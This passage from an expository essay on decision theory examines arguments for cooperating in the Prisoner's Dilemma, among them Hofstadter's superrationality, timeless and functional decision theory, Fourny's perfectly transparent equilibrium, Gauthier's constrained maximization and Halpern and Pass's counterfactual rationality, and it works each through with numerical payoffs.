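A causal decision theorist can accept the first four steps and still defect. If defecting is the only rational choice, both players will defect and so choose alike. Step 3 implies only that the players will end up in one of the two matching cells, but step 5 treats each player as able to pick between those cells.

The game theorist Ken Binmore calls this the fallacy of the twins. He thinks it confuses what rational players *will* do with what they *could* do. Once we know which act is rational, we can predict that both players will choose it. But to find out which act is rational, we have to compare each possible act with its alternatives, including ones that no rational player will take. If rationality required cooperation, I would know that the other player was going to cooperate, and I could get 3 instead of 2 by defecting. So rationality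 can't require cooperation. It can require defection, because mutual defection is the game's Nash equilibrium and neither player could gain by switching alone.

Defenders of the argument reply that you can't get that 3 from someone who reasons identically. To get it, you would have to find a reason for defecting that the other player misses, and you both find the same reasons. In a story of Hofstadter's, you and Jane have the same taste in music, and two concerts fall on the same night. You want to hear the better one yourself and have Jane report on the other. Her report would be valuable because she shares your taste, but her taste will also lead her to choose the same concert as you. Hoping that a twin will cooperate while you defect is self-defeating in the same way.

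This reply rules out the lopsided outcomes as impossible, but the same standard rules out mutual defection. If reason dictates cooperation, two perfectly rational players cannot both defect, just as two careful children cannot both get 49. Yet Step 4 compares mutual defection with mutual cooperation. Defenders therefore need to explain why players may consider mutual defection but not the lopsided outcomes, if all of them are impossible. Hofstadter partly recognizes this difficulty when he says it is misleading to tell the players to take their pick, because his letter really asked them to work something out.

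Binmore's test, like Nash equilibrium, holds the other player's act fixed while I vary mine. This is natural for two strangers in separate rooms, but impossible for two runs of the same deterministic program on the same input, because both must produce the same act. So the defenders' reply is strongest for exact copies, but the original argument was supposed to work for any two rational people.

### Rational, but not in the same way

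Two players can both be rational in the ordinary sense of maximising expected payoff given their beliefs, even if one follows evidential decision theory (EDT) and the other causal decision theory (CDT). If all I know is that the other player is rational, I don't know whether they accept the symmetry argument. If they reject it, they will defect, and a superrational player who knows this should defect as well.

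Step 2 is also doubtful as a general claim about games. In an example from Binmore (2008), two people rowing a boat need to keep the same rhythm. Many rhythms would work, and the one they settle on is a convention, so they could have chosen another without being irrational. Unlike a long division problem, theirs has no single rational answer. This doesn't directly help the case for defection or for cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, since that game has only one Nash equilibrium, but it means the comparison with arithmetic needs a defence for each game.

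A small calculation shows how much likeness a player needs. Suppose that, with probability q, the other player reasons exactly as I do and so does whatever I do. Otherwise they cooperate with some fixed probability f, whatever I do. Then:

- P(C | C) = q + (1 − q) × f
- P(C | D) = (1 − q) × f

The difference is q, whatever the value of f. By the gap condition, EDT recommends cooperating in the running game if q is at least 1/3. I therefore have to think there is at least a one-in-three chance that the other player would follow every step of my reasoning. None of the cooperators whose reasons Hofstadter reports had followed every step of his.

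Being alike can even make things worse. Bob Wolf, a logician who argued with Hofstadter about the letter, invented a game in which twenty former classmates sit alone, each with a button. Anyone who pushes gets $100. If nobody pushes, everyone gets $1,000, but a single push leaves those who held back with nothing. Nobody can gain by exploiting the others, and a player who is sure the others will hold back should do the same. A player who isn't sure should hold back only if there is at least a 10% chance that all nineteen others will. If their choices are independent and equally likely, each must have about an 89% chance of holding back.

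Suppose I feel a slight doubt. If the others are like me, they feel it too, and that gives all of us more reason to doubt. Hofstadter calls this "reverberant doubt" and thinks quick reasoners are more exposed to it than slow ones. He would hold back without hesitation, while Wolf would push even if the other players were all logicians.

### Choosing for every copy at once

In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2010) tried to make superrationality precise without relying on the word "rational". He treats a decision as the output of an abstract computation that may be running in several places. Similarly, someone who has not yet multiplied 678 by 987 may be unsure whether the answer is 669,186 or 669,168, but they should expect any two working calculators to give the same answer.

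Timeless decision theory (TDT) takes a causal diagram of the kind CDT uses and adds a node for the output of the agent's computation, with arrows to every place where that computation runs. The agent works out how good the world would be if the computation returned each possible answer, then returns the answer that leads to the best outcome. In Newcomb's problem, arrows lead both to the agent's act and to the predictor's simulation of the agent, so the agent takes one box. In the running game against an exact twin, arrows lead to both players' acts, so a TDT agent compares only the two matching outcomes and cooperates.

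TDT differs from evidential reasoning. In Yudkowsky's counterpart to Nozick's scholar case, a gene causes fatal throat abscesses and also makes people want to chew gum, which protects against the abscesses. A simple evidential reasoner would abstain, but TDT recommends chewing because the output of the decision does not affect the gene. For the same reason, a TDT agent should not cooperate merely because it and the other player share a temperament that influences their choices without making their reasoning the same.

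Yudkowsky also answers the puzzle about impossible outcomes. He admits that a deliberating agent always imagines impossible worlds, since a fixed computation has only one output. But until I finish deliberating, I don't know whether my computation returns "cooperate" or "defect", so I may consider both. I already know that it can't return one answer here and the other in my twin's room. On this view, a player may compare only the two outcomes in which both twins make the same choice. A causal decision theorist will object that this doesn't answer the original question, which was what I can bring about from this room.

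Functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares published in 2017, turns the idea into a single rule. It replaces the do(act = a) in CDT's formula with do(f = a), where "f = a" means the agent's decision function returns a. Intervening on the function affects everything that computes it, so FDT also recommends cooperating with an exact twin.

Neither theory is so clear about near-copies. Some differences plainly don't matter. Yudkowsky imagines a predictor who simulates Andy in a blue room when the real Andy is in a green one. If the colour of the walls doesn't affect Andy's decision, the simulated and real Andy can count as one computation. For a predictor who is sometimes wrong, Yudkowsky draws an arrow from the agent's computation to the prediction and attaches a probability to it. He calls this reasoning "somewhat ad-hoc". He points the arrow that way partly because a change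 in the agent would lead the predictor to change its simulation, while a change in the simulation would not change the agent.

That description does not fit two near-copies in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Neither simulates the other, so changing one would not change the other, and it is not obvious which way an arrow between them should point. Whether I should cooperate can depend on how I model the copy. Suppose my copy has a fault that reverses its final answer 10% of the time. If I treat it as my own computation plus some noise, cooperating is better by 1.4, the same margin as for an evidential reasoner whose opponent matches them 90% of the time. If I treat it as a different computation that my output does not affect, defecting is better by 1.

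The noisy model seems right in that case, because the fault comes in only at the end. A copy that has spent a year learning different things is a much harder case. An FDT agent would have to know what the copy's function would return if the agent's own function returned something that it does not in fact return, and Yudkowsky and Soares left open how to work that out in general. Yudkowsky expects imperfect prediction not to change TDT's advice when the relevant probabilities are close to 0 or 1. In the running game, evidential reasoners switch at a reliability of 2/3, which is not close to 0 or 1.

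### The Hofstadter equilibrium and its extension

The symmetry argument also applies only when both players have the same options and payoffs. In *Common Counterfactual Belief of Rationality Subsumes Superrationality on Symmetric Games*, Fourny (2017) formally defines superrationality for such games. A *Hofstadter equilibrium* is an outcome with the highest payoff among those in which all players choose the same strategy. In the running game it is mutual cooperation, which pays each player 2, while mutual defection pays 0. Fourny also proves that every Hofstadter equilibrium passes two weaker tests based on common counterfactual belief of rationality, roughly the assumption that everyone else would still be rational if one player acted differently.

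In an asymmetric game, "the same strategy" may have no meaning. *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (Fourny, 2017) therefore replaces symmetry with two assumptions. First, the players foresee the outcome correctly, and if one of them had acted differently, they would have foreseen the resulting outcome instead. Second, all the players are rational, and would still have been rational in that case. Any outcome consistent with both assumptions is a *perfectly transparent equilibrium*. The definition covers games in which players don't randomise and no player is indifferent between two outcomes.

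To find it, one works out the worst payoff that each act could bring a player. The best of these worst payoffs is the amount the player can guarantee. One then strikes out every outcome that gives any player less than their guarantee, recalculates the guarantees from the outcomes that remain, and repeats. The running game takes two rounds:

| Round | Worst payoff from cooperating | Worst payoff from defecting | Outcomes struck out |
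|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 0 | Both lopsided outcomes, where the cooperator gets −1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | Mutual defection, where both players get 0 |

In the first round, a player who foresaw a payoff of −1 would not cooperate, because defecting brings at least 0 whatever the other player does. This eliminates the outcomes in which only one player cooperates. In the second round, cooperating therefore guarantees mutual cooperation and a payoff of 2. A player who foresaw mutual defection, with its payoff of 0, would cooperate instead, so only mutual cooperation is left. It is stable on these assumptions, because a player who had defected would have ended up in mutual defection and received 0.

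This procedure does not depend on symmetry. If cooperating lowers one player's payoff by 2 instead of 1, mutual cooperation gives that player 1 and the other player 2, and the same two rounds lead to it. They do so in every two-player Prisoner's Dilemma without ties.

Fourny proves that a game has at most one such equilibrium. While two or more outcomes remain, at least one of them gives some player less than that player's guarantee, so the next round removes it. The equilibrium is also Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other outcome is better for one player without being worse for another. An outcome that was better for everybody would also have survived every round, contradicting uniqueness. *Perfect Prediction in Minkowski Spacetime* (Fourny, 2019) extends the idea to games in which players move at different times and may not see each other's moves.

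Some games have no perfectly transparent equilibrium. One of them is Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can go straight or swerve:

| | Other goes straight | Other swerves |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight | 0, 0 | 3, 1 |
| Swerve | 1, 3 | 2, 2 |

Swerving guarantees 1, so the first round removes the crash. A driver who goes straight can then only meet one who swerves, so going straight guarantees 3. No outcome gives both drivers 3, so the second round removes all the remaining outcomes and leaves no perfectly transparent equilibrium. Both drivers swerving is still the Hofstadter equilibrium, but it fails here because each driver would foresee that going straight was safe. Battle of the Sexes, in which two people want to meet but prefer different places, has no perfectly transparent equilibrium either. Fourny reports on about 12 million games with three strategies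 per player, of which about 9 million had one.

A causal decision theorist will reject the second round in the running game because it relies on the assumption that if I had cooperated, I would have been rational to do so. On the causal view, cooperating in a Prisoner's Dilemma is never rational. Fourny does not claim to refute that view, but says the reasoning requires only that players believe in perfect prediction.

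The procedure uses only the order of the payoffs. If cooperating gave the other player 1.01 instead of 3, mutual cooperation would be worth only 0.01 to each player but would still be the perfectly transparent equilibrium. An evidential reasoner would then need a gap of about 99% to cooperate. The results differ because the procedure assumes that predictions never fail. If predictions sometimes fail, a player can rationally cooperate, expecting 2, and unexpectedly get −1, so even the first round no longer eliminates the outcomes where only one player cooperates.

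## Is it rational to become a conditional cooperator whom others can partly read?

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), Gauthier bases the case for cooperation on character instead of perfect prediction or shared reasoning. He accepts the textbook view that a player who only compares the two acts will defect. But he thinks a rational person should also ask what kind of player would do best. If others can see that I cooperate with cooperators, they have a reason to cooperate with me, and that may benefit me more than the chance to exploit some of them.

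### From acts to dispositions

Gauthier compares two dispositions. A straight maximizer always takes the act with the highest expected payoff given what others do, and so defects in every Prisoner's Dilemma. A constrained maximizer cooperates with people she expects to cooperate and defects against the rest. In *Rational Intention, Rational Action*, Mintoff (1993) spells out the constrained maximizer's rule. She estimates how likely the other player is to cooperate and uses that estimate to calculate her expected payoff from cooperating. She then compares this payoff with what she would get if nobody cooperated, not with what she could get by defecting.

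Suppose a player thinks there is a 90% chance that the other player will cooperate in the running game. Her expected payoff is 3 × 0.9 − 1 = 1.7 if she cooperates and 3 × 0.9 = 2.7 if she defects, while mutual defection would give her 0. A straight maximizer defects because 2.7 is more than 1.7, whereas a constrained maximizer cooperates because 1.7 is more than 0. The constrained maximizer would cooperate at any estimate above 1/3, even though she gives up an expected payoff of 1 by doing so. A shopkeeper who keeps promises only because breaking them would lose him future business is still a straight maximizer.

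Gauthier first supposes that everyone's disposition is transparent. Let r now be the share of constrained maximizers in the population. A constrained maximizer meets another with probability r, and both then get 2. Otherwise she recognizes a straight maximizer, defects and gets 0, so her average is 2r. Nobody cooperates with a straight maximizer, so his average is 0. A constrained maximizer therefore does better on average as long as there is another one she could meet.

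According to *David Gauthier's Contractarian Moral Theory* (Uzan-Milofsky, 2006), Derek Parfit pointed out that an early version of Gauthier's argument assumed that people are transparent. Gauthier responded by assuming only that they are translucent, so that they sometimes misjudge each other's dispositions.

### How readable do players have to be?

Two more probabilities describe how well translucent players read each other. Let p be the chance that two constrained maximizers who meet recognise each other and cooperate. Let q be the chance that a constrained maximizer mistakes a straight one for her own kind and cooperates while he defects. In all other meetings both players defect and get 0. In the running game:

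- A constrained maximizer averages 2 × r × p − 1 × (1 − r) × q.
- A straight maximizer averages 3 × r × q.

The first is at least as large as the second if 2rp ≥ (1 − r)q + 3rq. Dividing by 2rq gives

**p/q ≥ 1 + 1/(2r).**

With general benefits and costs, the right-hand side is 1 + c/(r(b − c)).

| Share of constrained maximizers (r) | Lowest p/q at which constraint pays | Highest q if p is 0.8 |
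|---|---|---|
| Nearly everyone | 1.5 | 0.53 |
| One half | 2 | 0.40 |
| One quarter | 3 | 0.27 |
| One tenth | 6 | 0.13 |
| One hundredth | 51 | 0.016 |

Gauthier writes the condition on a scale that runs from 0 for a lone cooperator to 1 for a lone defector. If mutual defection is worth d on this scale and mutual cooperation is worth m, p/q must exceed

(1 − d)/(m − d) + [(1 − r)/r] × d/(m − d).

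In the running game, d = 1/4 and m = 3/4, so the first term is 1.5, the second is (1 − r)/(2r), and their sum is 1 + 1/(2r), as above. Gauthier's illustration spaces the four payoffs evenly, with d = 1/3 and m = 2/3. That game requires a higher ratio, which must exceed 3 if the population is evenly divided and 11 if only one person in ten is a constrained maximizer.

Rearranging this result shows how it relates to the gap condition. Other players cooperate with a constrained maximizer with probability rp and with a straight maximizer with probability rq. The difference between these probabilities, multiplied by b, must be at least c multiplied by how often a constrained maximizer cooperates. But a causal decision theorist can accept this difference, because if I could take on a disposition and others could then see it, my taking it on would cause them to treat me better.

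The ratio never falls below 1.5, even when almost everyone is a constrained maximizer. It grows without limit as constrained maximizers become rarer, so unless q is zero, the first one in a population of straight maximizers loses by being one. Uzan-Milofsky reports Gauthier's hope that people will get better at reading each other, so that p rises while q stays the same. But q also depends on how well straight maximizers disguise themselves, and they have a strong incentive to get better at it.

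### A newcomer among rule-followers

Gauthier's model leaves out one kind of mistake. Suppose Ann and Bob are both constrained maximizers. Ann recognises this about Bob, but Bob takes Ann for a straight maximizer. Ann cooperates and Bob defects, exploiting her by accident. In *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, Franssen (1994) improves the argument by allowing for accidental exploitation, and also examines which values the measures of translucency can take.

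In the running game, such accidents help constrained maximizers on average. Suppose each recognises the other with an independent probability of 0.8. Both then cooperate 64% of the time, and exactly one does 32% of the time. Mutual cooperation contributes 1.28 to each player's average payoff. Meetings where only one cooperates add another 0.32, because the defector gets 3 while the cooperator loses only 1. If a lone cooperator lost 4 instead, the same accidents would lower the average from 1.28 to 1.12.

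Franssen has a deeper complaint. The inequality treats r as a fact about the world, like the weather. That makes sense for a single newcomer who joins a population of people who simply follow rules. Two rational people who are both choosing a disposition are in a different position, since each has to work out what the other will choose. With p = 0.8 and q = 0.2, their choice looks like this:

| | Other becomes constrained | Other stays straight |
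|---|---|---|
| Become constrained | 1.6, 1.6 | −0.2, 0.6 |
| Stay straight | 0.6, −0.2 | 0, 0 |

The choice between dispositions is no longer a Prisoner's Dilemma. It is a Nash equilibrium for both players to become constrained, but also for both to stay straight. I should become constrained if I think there is at least a one-in-six chance that the other player will, and I can't work out from the argument whether there is. Franssen concludes that two rational players will both become constrained only under very demanding assumptions. Still, choosing dispositions instead of acts makes mutual cooperation possible in equilibrium, which it was not in the original game.

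Mintoff makes the same point by accusing Gauthier of inconsistency. Gauthier insists that players choosing between cooperating and defecting must treat each other's choices as responsive to their own, but when the same players choose dispositions, he lets each treat the other's disposition as fixed. Gauthier calls the choice of disposition a "heuristic device" for showing which disposition is more useful to have. Mintoff doubts that this helps, since how useful a disposition is still depends on which dispositions other people have.

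Sobel (1993), in *Straight Versus Constrained Maximization*, rejects the argument even for transparent agents. He too asks what happens if other people's dispositions depend on mine, and he adds a case with three players. Row and Column are constrained maximizers, and Level is a straight maximizer. Row and Column get 3 each if they cooperate while Level defects, and 2 each if everyone defects, so their rule has them cooperate even though they know Level will defect. Because defecting dominates, Level gets more than he would by cooperating, so he has no reason to change even though everyone can see his disposition.

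In a group, a constrained maximizer can't always withhold cooperation from a cheater without also withholding it from the honest members. Uzan-Milofsky's example is a race in which all the athletes have agreed not to take steroids. A runner who suspects one rival of cheating can't take steroids against that rival alone, because taking them also cheats the honest runners. Gauthier needs some way to exclude straight maximizers from the benefits of cooperation, and Uzan-Milofsky objects that Gauthier says little about how this would work or what burdens it would impose.

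### Waiting for each other

Even two perfectly transparent constrained maximizers may fail to cooperate. Each will cooperate if it expects the other to, and both know this, but it doesn't follow that either expects the other to cooperate. Mintoff compares them to two people who are each waiting for the other to make the first move.

It would be circular to repair the definition by saying that constrained maximizers cooperate with anyone they believe to be a constrained maximizer. Somebody who did not already know what a constrained maximizer was could not use that definition to find one. The philosopher Richmond Campbell suggested looking for a separate property, such as being ready to return cooperation when moving second. Mintoff replies that a person can be trustworthy without being trusting. Such a person would always return cooperation when moving second but, for fear of exploitation,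 would defect when both players move at once. Under Campbell's definition, a constrained maximizer would cooperate with this person despite knowing that the person was about to defect.

These are objections to the definition, and Mintoff thinks the idea behind the argument is sound. Two constrained maximizers who recognise each other need only settle on the better of two ways of matching. Sugden's *On David Gauthier's Theories of Coordination and Cooperation* discusses a simple case of this problem. Two footballers have a 10% chance of scoring if both go left, an 11% chance if both go right, and no chance if they go different ways. Going right together is obviously better, but a player who asks only "what should I do, given what I expect my teammate to do?" gets no answer until he knows what his teammate expects of him.

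Players in a Prisoner's Dilemma who ask "what should *we* do?" can see at once that they should both cooperate. Philosophers and economists call this team reasoning, and Sugden thinks constrained maximization is best understood as a version of it. Binmore and others have objected to Gauthier that cooperating in a Prisoner's Dilemma contradicts game theory by definition. Sugden replies that if the payoffs measure what a person would prefer with no other rational player involved, they don't determine how that person must choose in a game. Cooperation still needs a justification, but looking for one is not incoherent.

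### The missing dispositions

Gauthier considers only two dispositions, but there are many more, such as always cooperating. A constrained maximizer who meets an unconditional cooperator cooperates and gets 2, while a more selective player could defect and get 3. If there are enough unconditional cooperators, constrained maximization is not the most profitable disposition.

Wärneryd (2009) shows in *Observable Strategies* that no set of strategies can include every possible way of responding to the strategies in it. Suppose a set did, with each strategy stating what to do against every strategy in the set. We could then construct a new strategy that, against each member, does the opposite of what that member does against itself. The new strategy differs from every member in at least one reply, so it was not in the set. Therefore, no game can both let players see each other's strategies perfectly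 and let them respond to what they see in every possible way. Game theorists who study programs avoid the problem by allowing only strategies that can be written as code.

Wärneryd's own solution is to divide all strategies into two classes and let each player learn only the class of the other's strategy. Suppose the first class contains a single strategy: cooperate with the first class and defect against the second. Every other strategy is in the second class. If both players use the single first-class strategy in the running game, each gets 2. If one player switches to any other strategy, the other player defects and the one who switched gets at most 0, so this is an equilibrium.

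Conditional cooperation can be an equilibrium even if players can't recognise their own kind. In another of Wärneryd's examples, the first class contains every strategy that cooperates with the first class, including the one that cooperates with everybody. A player only has to learn how the other would treat a cooperator, not the other's whole character. Always defecting is also an equilibrium in both examples, so being readable makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

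### Does a good disposition make the act rational?

Parfit's hitchhiker, the case of the driver and the dying stranger in the desert, avoids most of these difficulties. Only the driver has to read anyone, and the stranger isn't choosing against another agent. Let L be the value of the rescue and c the payment. If the driver believes an honest stranger with probability p and a dishonest one with probability q, honesty is worth p × (L − c) and dishonesty is worth q × L. Honesty does at least as well if p/q is at least L/(L − c). With L = 3 and c = 1, this threshold is 1.5, the same as in a population almost entirely of constrained maximizers. If the stranger's life is worth $1,000,000 to him and he has to pay $1,000, the threshold is about 1.001.

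So he should want to be the kind of person who pays. But once he is safely in town, he should not pay under causal decision theory (CDT), since paying can't bring about a rescue that has already happened. He should not pay under evidential decision theory (EDT) either, because he knows that he got the lift, so paying is no longer evidence of anything he cares about. A constrained maximizer who knows for certain that her partner has cooperated is in the same position. The gap is zero, and defecting gets her 3 instead of 2.

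Gauthier thinks he should pay. *Retaliation Rationalized* (MacIntosh, 1991) reconstructs the reasoning as follows. It is rational to form an intention if having it best serves one's ends, and if the intention is rational, so is acting on it. Critics deny that acting on a rational intention must itself be rational. Gregory Kavka, a philosopher who wrote on nuclear deterrence, held that it can be rational to make oneself act irrationally. He used the economist Thomas Schelling's example of a small country that commits itself to fight any invasion by a far stronger neighbour. The commitment may well keep the neighbour out, but if the neighbour invades anyway, fighting is still a disaster. David Lewis took the same view of nuclear threats.

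Parfit attacked the step with stories about threats, and Chappell retells one in *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions*. Tom always carries out his threats, however much they harm him, and everyone can see this. He straps on a bomb and threatens to blow up himself and his neighbour Joe unless Joe shines his shoes. Joe does so, and afterwards takes a pill that makes him visibly disposed to ignore threats. Tom sees this and leaves him alone. Later, Tom has a mental lapse and threatens Joe again, Joe ignores him, and both men die. Joe had good reason to take the pill, but that doesn't make it sensible to ignore Tom's threat.

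Sobel makes the same point with another example. If only people who don't want wealth got it, wanting wealth would be useless. The desire might still be reasonable, because what makes wealth worth wanting would not have changed.

Gauthier replied that I cannot form an intention to retaliate if I already know that retaliating would be irrational. Mintoff finds this ambiguous. It could mean that I can't form the intention and stay rational, which Kavka accepts, or that I can't form it at all, which is false, since I could expose myself to influences that would make me irrational in the required way. Gauthier also argued that a fully rational person assesses whole policies first and uses that assessment to decide what to do on each occasion. Kavka granted that this may be partly right, but he thought a sensible person still reconsiders a plan when the stakes are high and the plan can no longer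 achieve its purpose.

This last point is awkward for Gauthier even when a disposition has worked perfectly. In *Two Gauthiers?*, MacIntosh (1989) points out that once my constraint has induced you to cooperate, I would do best to drop it and defect. If rational acts are those that flow from the disposition it is now best to have, I should defect after all. MacIntosh sees two ways of understanding a disposition that survives this:

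- It could be a permanent mechanism, like a compulsion that hypnosis has induced. It would then make me cooperate, but cooperating would be neither voluntary nor rational.
- It could be a new preference for cooperating with people who share that preference. Cooperating would then be rational, but it would no longer be a constraint, because I would be doing what I most wanted.

MacIntosh prefers the second, which makes cooperating rational by changing the payoffs. If cooperating with a fellow cooperator is worth more than 1 extra unit to me, I get more than 3 from it and am no longer playing the original game.

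Parfit also put his objection as a dilemma, which Dean (1997) adapts to Gauthier's theory in *A Defence Of Constrained Maximization*. Suppose straight maximization recommends that I become a constrained maximizer. If straight maximization is the true theory of rationality, constrained maximization is false, because the two conflict. If it is not, its recommendation gives me no reason to follow it. Dean answers that the two theories agree when nobody else's choice is involved, and that a person can choose a policy in such a setting, before meeting anyone. This reply depends on treating other people's dispositions as fixed, which Franssen and Mintoff dispute.

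Dean's main defence separates the aim of a theory of rationality from the policy that serves it, and does not rely on rationality passing from a disposition to an act. Both of Gauthier's characters aim to do as well as possible by their own preferences. The rational policy is the one that best serves this aim, and a rational act is one that follows that policy. Dean finds hints of this approach in Gauthier's 1989 paper "In the Neighbourhood of the Newcomb-Predictor", where Gauthier adopts Parfit's talk of a theory's aim. Dean also answers the objection that a policy goes out of date once it has served its purpose. If a policy is the best one for a certain situation, he replies, it would be perverse to call it wrong merely because that situation has arisen.

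Gauthier later gave up part of his position. MacIntosh (2013), in *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*, describes a criterion on which one should never act on an intention if one expects that doing so would leave one worse off than never having formed it. The hitchhiker passes this test, because paying leaves him $1,000 poorer, but without the intention to pay he would have died in the desert. A constrained maximizer who cooperates with a known cooperator also passes, since she gets 2 instead of 0. Joe fails, because he dies if he ignores the bomb, whereas without the pill he would only have had to shine some shoes. The criterion therefore permits keeping promises and forbids carrying out disastrous threats, which matches most people's intuitions.

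Critics can still ask why the hitchhiker should compare paying with a death he has already escaped, when his actual alternative is to walk away with the money. In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, Parfit (2001) stresses Gauthier's concession that a moral act may be worse for the person who does it, and that the person may know this. The concession is decisive for someone who judges acts by their consequences from now on, but someone who judges ways of deliberating by how well a life conducted that way goes can accept it, because the hitchhiker got the lift by being willing to pay.

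### Feelings that show

Readable dispositions might survive natural selection even if the philosophers' objections are right, because selection depends on how well an agent fares, not on whether its acts are rational. The economist Robert Frank argued in the 1980s that the function of emotions is to provide such dispositions. Suppose someone feels guilt worth more than 1 unit after exploiting a cooperator. Exploitation is then worth less than 2 to this person, who therefore prefers to cooperate. The guilt leaves them worse off in money or food, because they pass up a gain of 1. It can make up for this loss if others notice it and choose them as a partner.

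This requires signs of guilt or sympathy that people without those feelings can't easily produce. As evidence that such signs exist, Wärneryd mentions the psychologist Paul Ekman's report that people find it hard to lie without giving themselves away through facial expressions they can't consciously control.

Frank did not expect defectors to die out, because looking closely at people takes effort. In the running game, suppose a cooperator can give up k to be sure of finding another cooperator, which leaves 2 − k. If a share h of the population cooperates, taking whoever comes along is worth 3h − 1 on average. The two options are equal when h = 1 − k/3, or 90% if k is 0.3. Below that share, cooperators look before they deal and earn 1.7 while defectors earn 0, so cooperators become more common. Above it, nobody looks, and defectors earn 1 more than cooperators, so defectors spread until looking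 is worthwhile again.

All of this assumes that a close look reveals a player's true disposition. Biologists illustrate the difficulty with a "green beard", a visible mark that happens to go with a disposition to help others who have the mark. Suppose a share x of the bearded players in the running game are mimics, who grow the beard and defect. A true cooperator who meets bearded players then averages 2 − 3x, and a mimic averages 3 − 3x. The mimic is ahead by exactly 1, however many mimics there are. In Gauthier's terms, q rises towards p, and p/q falls below 1.5. To keep mimics out, a signal such as a smile would have to lower a mimic's payoff by at least 1 more than it lowers a cooperator's, which is as much as a cooperator gives up by cooperating.

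Wärneryd therefore doubts that evolution would favour traits that honestly reveal, even roughly, how their bearers decide. He cites evolutionary work on cheap talk, meaning signals that don't directly affect payoffs. In Arthur Robson's 1990 model, a population of defectors meets a few mutants with a "secret handshake", who cooperate with anyone who gives the signal and defect otherwise. The mutants spread because they get 2 from each other and lose nothing to the defectors, who don't know the signal. In a Prisoner's Dilemma their success is temporary, because later mutants give the handshake and then defect.

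The handshake works better in coordination games. If the whole population of footballers has settled on going left, mutants who signal and then go right together score more often, and a mimic who gives the signal but goes left scores nothing. Nobody gains by faking the signal, so the better convention can last.

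## What follows if a change of mind may be noticed?

Gauthier's players read each other's settled characters. People can also give themselves away at the moment they decide to depart from their plan. Halpern and Pass study players who allow for this. Each may believe that if she switched strategy, the other player would switch too.

In their example of two firms whose board meetings may leak, suing brings a small reward r, and being sued costs a larger penalty p. Suppose each firm expects the other not to sue, but thinks that its own decision to sue would leak with probability ε and that the other firm would then sue too. Suing gains r but adds an expected penalty of ε × p, so neither firm sues if ε × p is greater than r. Subtracting 2 from every payoff in the running game turns it into the firms' game with r = 1 and p = 3, so a leak probability above 1/3 deters defection. Halpern and Pass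 remark that two countries might both benefit from spying on each other.

### What would happen if I switched?

Halpern and Pass keep the original game and add beliefs about what would happen if a player switched. They do so because modelling the leak with extra moves would take endlessly many, since each firm could respond to a leak and its response could leak too. The modeller would also have to define what it means to intend an act that one may still revise, and specify what a firm does if it hears nothing but suspects a change of plan.

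They do this with a *counterfactual structure*, which lists possible states of the world and specifies what every player does and believes in each. A "closest-state function" gives the state that would result if a given player in a given state switched to a given strategy. The player must use that strategy in the resulting state, and if she was already using it, the state must stay the same. There are no other restrictions, so the other players may also act differently in the new state. A player is rational in a state if no switch would raise her expected utility.

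Bonanno's *Counterfactuals and the Prisoner's Dilemma* gives an example with two states. Both players cooperate in the first and both defect in the second. Suppose I am in the first state and know it, and the closest state in which I defect is the second. With the running game's payoffs, I get 2 by cooperating and would get 0 if I defected, so it is rational for me to cooperate. In standard game theory, the closest state in which I defect would instead be one where the other player still cooperates, so cooperating would be irrational.

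### Which acts survive

Halpern and Pass then ask what players can do if they all take each other to be rational. Under their condition, *common counterfactual belief of rationality*, every player is rational. Each player also believes that all the others are rational, and would still be rational if she switched. She believes that all the others believe this too, and would still believe it if she switched, and so on. She doesn't have to believe that her own alternatives would be rational, since she may be avoiding them because they would be mistakes.

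Under this condition, the two-state example needs further states, in which only one player cooperates. If I defected and the other player defected in return, his defection would have to be rational. It would not be rational if he knew I had defected and thought he could restore mutual cooperation by cooperating, because he would get 0 instead of 2. He must therefore expect that if he cooperated, I would still defect, leaving him with −1. The other player thus responds to a switch from mutual cooperation to defection, but not to a switch from mutual defection to cooperation.

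Halpern and Pass prove that the strategies compatible with this condition are exactly those that survive repeated removal of *minimax-dominated* strategies. A strategy is minimax dominated if the best it could yield is less than the worst that some other strategy could yield. No belief about how other people would react can justify such a strategy. I can justify any other strategy by believing that the others are doing what suits me best and would do whatever hurt me most if I switched.

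A small version of one of their games shows how the removal works. Two players each name 1, 2 or 3. Both receive the smaller of the two numbers, and if the numbers differ, the player who named the larger one gets an extra 0.5. Naming 1 yields 1, while naming 2 or 3 yields at least 1.5, so 1 is removed. Naming 2 then yields 2, while naming 3 yields at least 2.5, so 2 is also removed and only 3 remains.

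The same game shows why the condition has to cover what players *would* do if someone switched. Suppose we both name 2 and I consider naming 3. I would gain unless the other player dropped to 1, in which case I would get 1.5 instead of 2. Fear of that could keep me at 2 if I believed only that the other player is rational when I name 2. It couldn't if I believed that he would also be rational after I switched, because naming 1 is never rational.

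In the running game, cooperating yields between −1 and 2, and defecting yields between 0 and 3. These ranges overlap, so neither act is minimax dominated, and the theorem permits both. If players believe that switching would leave everyone else's acts and beliefs unchanged, the condition reduces to the ordinary standard of rational play, which only defection meets.

Halpern and Pass show that if the players also know what the others are actually doing, each must get at least the payoff she could guarantee herself using the surviving strategies. In the running game that payoff is 0, which rules out the two outcomes where only one player cooperates and leaves mutual cooperation and mutual defection. Perfectly transparent equilibrium selects only mutual cooperation, but Fourny notes that it relies on a stronger assumption about rationality.

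The theorem is permissive because it allows any belief about reactions. Even if cooperating gave the other player only 1.01, cooperation would survive, because a player might be certain of being caught. Halpern and Pass suggest limiting how much a player's beliefs may shift when she considers switching, but they leave this version for future work. Cooperation would be rational in the running game only if the limit were at least 1/3, the same gap that an evidential reasoner needs.

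### How likely must detection be?

Capraro and Halpern replace "any belief" with two probabilities. A player who intends to cooperate thinks the other player will cooperate with probability β. She also thinks that if she changed her mind, then with probability d he would notice and defect.

If she cooperates, she expects β × b − c. If she switches to defection, the other player cooperates only if he was going to anyway and fails to notice, which has probability (1 − d) × β. She then expects (1 − d) × β × b. Cooperating is at least as good if

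β × b − c ≥ (1 − d) × β × b, which simplifies to **d × β × b ≥ c.**

With d = 0.5 and β = 0.8, she expects 0.8 × 3 − 1 = 1.4 from cooperating and 0.5 × 0.8 × 3 = 1.2 from defecting, so she cooperates. If d is 0, defecting is always better, as in the textbook Prisoner's Dilemma.

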